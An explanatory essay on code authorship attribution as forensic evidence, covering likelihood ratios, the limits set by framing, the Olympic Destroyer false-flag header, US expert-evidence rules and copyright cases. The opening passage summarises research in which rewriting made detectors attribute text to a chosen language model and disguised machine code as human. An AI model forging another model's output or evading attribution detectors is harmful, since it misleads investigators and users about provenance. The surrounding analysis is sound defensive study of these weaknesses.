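Classifiers that the attack had never queried attributed 60.8% of the rewritten summaries to the chosen model, averaged over four kinds of document. The figure was 70.2% for news articles. The best earlier rewriting method averaged 33.1%. Yuan and colleagues point out that a service could use such forgery to sell a cheap model's output as that of an expensive one. Rewriting an open model's summaries to look like those of a chosen commercial model worked 68.3% of the time.

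None of the code studies above tried to pass off one model's program as another's. Orel and colleagues come closest with their fourth class, machine-generated code from prompts or training designed to make it look human. ModernBERT classified 72% of this code correctly, but labelled 19% as ordinary machine-generated code and 7% as human-written. That is a fairly good result, but ModernBERT had trained on examples of the same disguise.

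A forger has less freedom with code than with prose, because the code still has to run. But they can change the comments without affecting how the code runs, and Guo and colleagues' classifier was more accurate when the code included comments. Someone who wanted to blame a faulty program on a rival's assistant could start by having that assistant rewrite the comments.

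## What an attribution is worth as evidence

Suppose the 2015 random forest names Bob as the author of a piece of malware. Its accuracy describes its results on many files, but an investigator has one file and wants to know how much the answer "Bob" should add to the suspicion against him. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) sets out the two hypotheses for an authorship case. Under $H_p$ the suspect wrote the disputed document, and under $H_d$ the suspect did not. For a piece of evidence $E$, the ratio is

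$$LR = \frac{P(E\mid H_p)}{P(E\mid H_d)}$$

Here $E$ is the answer "Bob". If that answer is equally probable whether or not Bob wrote the file, the ratio is 1 and the evidence is worthless.

### From accuracy to a ratio

With 204 candidates, the forest was about 90% accurate on contest code. This example uses 90% and assumes that the true author is one of the candidates, that the system is equally accurate for all of them, that its errors are spread evenly over the other 203, and that nobody has tampered with the code. If Bob wrote the file, the system answers "Bob" with probability 0.9. If another candidate wrote it, the system answers "Bob" with probability 0.1/203, or about 0.0005.

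$$LR = \frac{0.9}{0.1/203} \approx 1{,}800$$

The assumption about errors matters a lot because classifiers confuse people with similar styles. If half of the errors on Alice's files go to Bob, the system answers "Bob" for 5% of her files. For an investigator deciding between the two, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18.

Accuracy on ordinary code is much lower, but even an inaccurate system provides some evidence. The 2018 network picked the right developer from 81 candidates for 34.6% of the GitHub files. If its errors were spread evenly over the other candidates, the likelihood ratio would be about 42.

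These figures use only the name. The confidence score adds information, since 70% of the votes is stronger evidence than 15%, but it isn't a likelihood ratio. To convert it to one, an analyst has to collect files of known authorship and count how often each score occurs for the right person and for the wrong one. If scores around 0.4 are 30 times as common for the right person as for the wrong one, a score of 0.4 gives a ratio of 30. This conversion is called calibration. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation*, no verification method for prose gives well-calibrated ratios without it. The files must also resemble the disputed one, so a system calibrated on contest entries would give unreliable ratios for malware.

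### The ceiling set by framing

Now drop the assumption that nobody tampered. Let $p$ be the probability that, if somebody else wrote the code, that person tried to frame Bob, and let $s$ be the probability that such an attempt succeeds. With accuracy $a$ and $n$ candidates, the ratio becomes

$$LR = \frac{a}{p\,s + (1-p)\frac{1-a}{n-1}}$$

The first term in the denominator accounts for successful framing and the second for honest error. Here $s$ is 77%, the success rate Quiring and colleagues measured against the random forest.

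| Chance that another author tried to frame Bob | 90% accuracy | 99% accuracy | Perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 20,000 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 710 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| 1% | 110 | 128 | 130 |
| 10% | 12 | 13 | 13 |

A better system reduces only honest errors, so the denominator can't fall below $ps$ and the ratio can never exceed $1/(ps)$. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% makes the evidence eleven times as strong if there is no risk of framing, but only 16% stronger if the risk is 1%.

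Testing more files doesn't remove the ceiling either. Suppose the system attributes two files from the same project to Bob. If honest errors are independent, the ratio is over three million without framing but about 140 with a 1% risk of framing, because somebody who wanted to frame Bob would have rewritten both files.

The 77% rate is for an attacker who could see the system's scores. The rate was 52% with a substitute model. That raises the ratio at a 1% risk from 110 to about 160, so keeping the system private helps only a little.

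Nobody has measured $p$, and it differs from person to person. If the true author had a 1% chance of framing somebody and picked the victim at random from the other 203, the chance that Bob was framed would be tiny, and the ratio would stay at about 1,700. The ceiling matters for obvious scapegoats, such as a colleague with a known grudge or a hacking group already under suspicion, and these are also the people an investigator is most likely to look at.

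If Bob may have disguised his code, an answer that names someone else is also weak evidence. Without tampering, the system names someone else for 10% of Bob's own files and for nearly all files by others, so that answer is about a tenth as probable if he is the author as if he is not. But if there is a 50% chance that he would have used the evasion attack, which succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that the system names someone else when he is the author rises from 10% to about 55%, and the answer does little to clear him.

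### Who else could have written it

A ratio of 1,800 doesn't mean that the odds are 1,800 to 1 that Bob wrote the code. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) gives the rule for combining the ratio with everything else known about the case:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR$$

The forensic expert's task is to estimate the ratio, while the prior odds come from the other evidence. The table shows the probability that Bob is the author once the system has named him:

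| Before the attribution | No framing | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
| One of 204 equal suspects | 90% | 35% | 5% |

The 90% in the second row is the system's accuracy. It equals the probability that the named person is the author only if all candidates were equally likely to be the author before the analysis, the author is certain to be on the list, and nobody has tried to mislead the system.

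The second of these conditions is the hardest to guarantee. Suppose 10,000 people are equally likely to have written the malware, but the system knows only 204 of them and must always name one of those. If each of the 10,000 wrote one such program, the system would attribute about 49 programs to Bob. On average, 0.9 of these would be his own, 0.1 would come from the other 203 candidates combined, and 48 would come from the 9,796 outsiders, if the system spreads their programs evenly over the list. An attribution to Bob would therefore be correct about 2% of the time.

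A system that can answer "unknown" would avoid many of these errors, but the existing tests with outsiders suggest caution. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' verification experiment falsely matched about 18% of the outsiders' files, which limits the ratio to under 6. In Choi and colleagues' three-candidate test, GPT-4o would name each innocent candidate about 29% of the time when the true author was absent, giving a ratio of about 3.5.

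### A planted fingerprint

Attackers have forged technical evidence to frame others. On 9 February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and disrupted thousands of computers. The attackers had left a false trail to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, by forging file metadata rather than coding style.

The metadata was the Rich header, a block that Microsoft's linker writes into most Windows programs. It lists the tools that built the program and how many items each produced, so it can serve as a fingerprint of a developer's set-up. Security Affairs quotes the Russian security company Kaspersky as saying that its system found a 100% match with known Lazarus components and no overlap with any other file in its records. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that this match, together with other similarities,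 led researchers to conclude preliminarily that Lazarus was responsible.

Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, explains how analysts found the forgery. The header listed components from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the program referred to a Windows library that didn't exist when that version came out and contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts rebuilt nearly the same program with Visual Studio 2010, they got an entirely different header. They also found a version, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack, whose header looked genuine. They suspect that the attackers forgot to fake it in their hurry.

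The code also resembled Lazarus's work. Both programs overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, though the Lazarus program then renamed each file before deleting it. The analysts considered this "no more than a weak link".

Even if a fingerprint never matches another group by accident, its likelihood ratio is limited because another group could forge it. Copying a header succeeds practically every time, so $s$ is about 1 and the ceiling is $1/p$. If there is a one in a hundred chance that another group would plant the header, a perfect match has a likelihood ratio of 100.

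In 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists two of them as developers of Olympic Destroyer components. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment also describes code written to look like Lazarus's. These are accusations, not court findings.

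Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) used the case to warn that hackers could incriminate innocent parties. The case does show that $p$ isn't zero for a group that investigators already suspect. It is weaker evidence about coding style, which is harder to copy than a header. A forged style would also be harder to expose. Analysts caught the header by comparing it with the program it described, but a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop contradicts nothing else in the file.

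### What a US court asks for

Two main decisions underlie how American federal courts treat scientific evidence. In *Frye* (1923), an appeals court excluded a lie-detector test because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one factor among several and told judges to examine reliability themselves. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a judge applying *Frye* could in effect count how many scientists in the field accepted a method, while a judge applying *Daubert* has to understand the science.

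The *Daubert* factors aren't a strict checklist, but code attribution does well on some and badly on others:

| Factor | Code attribution |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method, and have they? | Yes, on files whose authors are known |
| Peer review and publication | Yes, at established security conferences |
| Known or potential error rate | About 10% on contest code, 65% to 72% on GitHub code for the same two older systems, and far higher under attack |
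| Standards that control its use | Each research team chooses its own features, candidates and thresholds |
| General acceptance | Disputed among the researchers themselves |

The main difficulty is the error rate, which varies greatly with the code and the candidate programmers. An expert in a malware case could not rely on the 10% figure, because it was measured on a different task.

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony probably meets its conditions, which include sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Under the notes to the 2023 amendment, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and judges should obtain an estimate of its error rate where possible. Under older notes, courts consider whether the expert has accounted for obvious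 alternative explanations, such as framing in a malware case. By this standard, an expert should not testify that Bob wrote a program, but might defensibly testify that the system's answer is some number of times more probable if Bob wrote it than if someone else did, given tests on comparable code and a stated assumption about tampering.

The rule doesn't require proof that the expert is right, and according to the notes, judges rarely exclude expert testimony. Weak attribution evidence could therefore reach a jury. The 2023 amendment addresses one way this happens, because many judges had wrongly left doubts about an expert's method for the jury to weigh.

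Another gap concerns AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a language model's opinion on who wrote a file. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that Rule 702 covers an expert who uses AI but doesn't clearly cover a witness who only ran the tool. The committee drafted a Rule 707 to apply the same standards to such output, and its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported that any version of the rule was more than three years away at the earliest.

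### Coding style in real cases

Court judgments that rest on the output of a code-attribution system are hard to find. Coding style has come up in copyright cases, but the programmers in those cases used it as a defence, and nobody disputed who had written the code.

In *Delrina v Triolet*, which the Ontario Court of Appeal decided in 2002, a company claimed that a rival's program infringed its copyright. The same programmer, Duncombe, had written both programs. According to the law firm ROBIC (2017), the trial judge thought that this and the programs' shared functions explained many of the similarities. The appeal court found no error in that reasoning.

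The same defence was less successful in England. Zacaroli (2023), in *PQ Systems Europe Ltd v Aughton*, heard a claim by two related makers of quality-control software against Jeff Aughton, who had written both programs in dispute. The law firm EIP's summary, *PQ Systems Europe Ltd & Anor v Aughton & Anor*, reports that the experts agreed the programs were similar in structure, format and naming. Aughton attributed this to his "own idiosyncratic style". But some of the matches were in places where nothing required a particular order, and neither expert could think of a technical reason for them. The judge found that Aughton had copied those parts, which damaged his credibility but didn't prove that he had copied a substantial part of the program.

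A stylometric system could not have settled either case. If the same person wrote both programs, their styles should match whether or not the second is a copy, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Useful evidence, such as a long list in the same arbitrary order, has to be more probable if the programmer copied the code than if they wrote it again out of habit.

Courts have examined authorship analysis of prose more directly. In March 2010, US judge Clark Waddoups held a four-day *Daubert* hearing on an expert's analysis of three written messages and three envelopes (*Memorandum Decision and Order Re: Authorial Attribution*). An expert on coding style could expect at least as much scrutiny, since coding-style analysis is newer in court.

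### Unfit for use, or a useful lead

Quiring and colleagues judged current attribution methods unfit for practical use, but they also write that attribution could be a powerful tool if it were accurate and robust. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio supports their concern about false allegations. It also means that even a far more accurate system would have this problem unless it were harder to fool.

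The researchers behind the 2015 system and its successors intended a more modest use. Brayboy (2016), in *Malicious coders will lose anonymity as identity-finding research matures*, quotes Richard Harang of the US Army Research Laboratory, who described a toolkit to help analysts identify malware authors faster. Analysts were doing this by hand, reconciling different kinds of forensic evidence after an attack. Brayboy also reports that the right person was almost always among the system's top five names. MalwareTips, a security forum, quotes researchers who thought stylistic analysis was unlikely to provide a "smoking gun" for malware but expected it to contribute to attribution.

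The early Drexel University paper *Dusting for Cyber Fingerprints* compared syntactic features to fingerprints and stated that nobody could alter them at will without changing what the program does. Rewriting attacks have since disproved this claim.

A ratio of 110 is excellent for choosing whom to investigate first, but a poor basis for a conviction when there are thousands of possible authors. The investigator still has to look for other kinds of evidence, such as version history, login records or a draft on the suspect's computer. Simko and colleagues also mention network traces and memory dumps, which their study left out. If two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply, so a login record with a ratio of 50 would raise 110 to 5,500. But somebody who steals Bob's password and imitates his style produces both pieces of evidence, so they aren't independent. Version history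 can also be faked, because Git records whatever author name the user has configured. The hosting service's login records are harder to fake.

A careful human reader adds some protection too. If Simko and colleagues' analysts were as accurate on the victim's own programs as on genuine programs in general, an analyst's attribution to the victim has a likelihood ratio against forgery of 0.927/0.566, or about 1.6, without a warning and 0.762/0.237, or about 3.2, with one. If people and classifiers err independently, agreement between the forest and a warned analyst raises the ratio at a 1% risk of framing from 110 to about 350.

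Attribution therefore remains useful when it only decides what someone looks at next. A maintainer can use it to review suspicious changes first, as Ravich and Fire propose, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. A university can use it to pick out assignments that don't resemble a student's earlier work, then ask the student to explain the code. It could also help settle which of two people wrote an old program, if dated copies exist from before the dispute. In that case the list of candidates is complete, and neither person had a reason to forge anything when the code was written. A system's top match is not good grounds for dismissing an employee or charging a suspect, because the real author may not be on the list and someone may have imitated that person's style.
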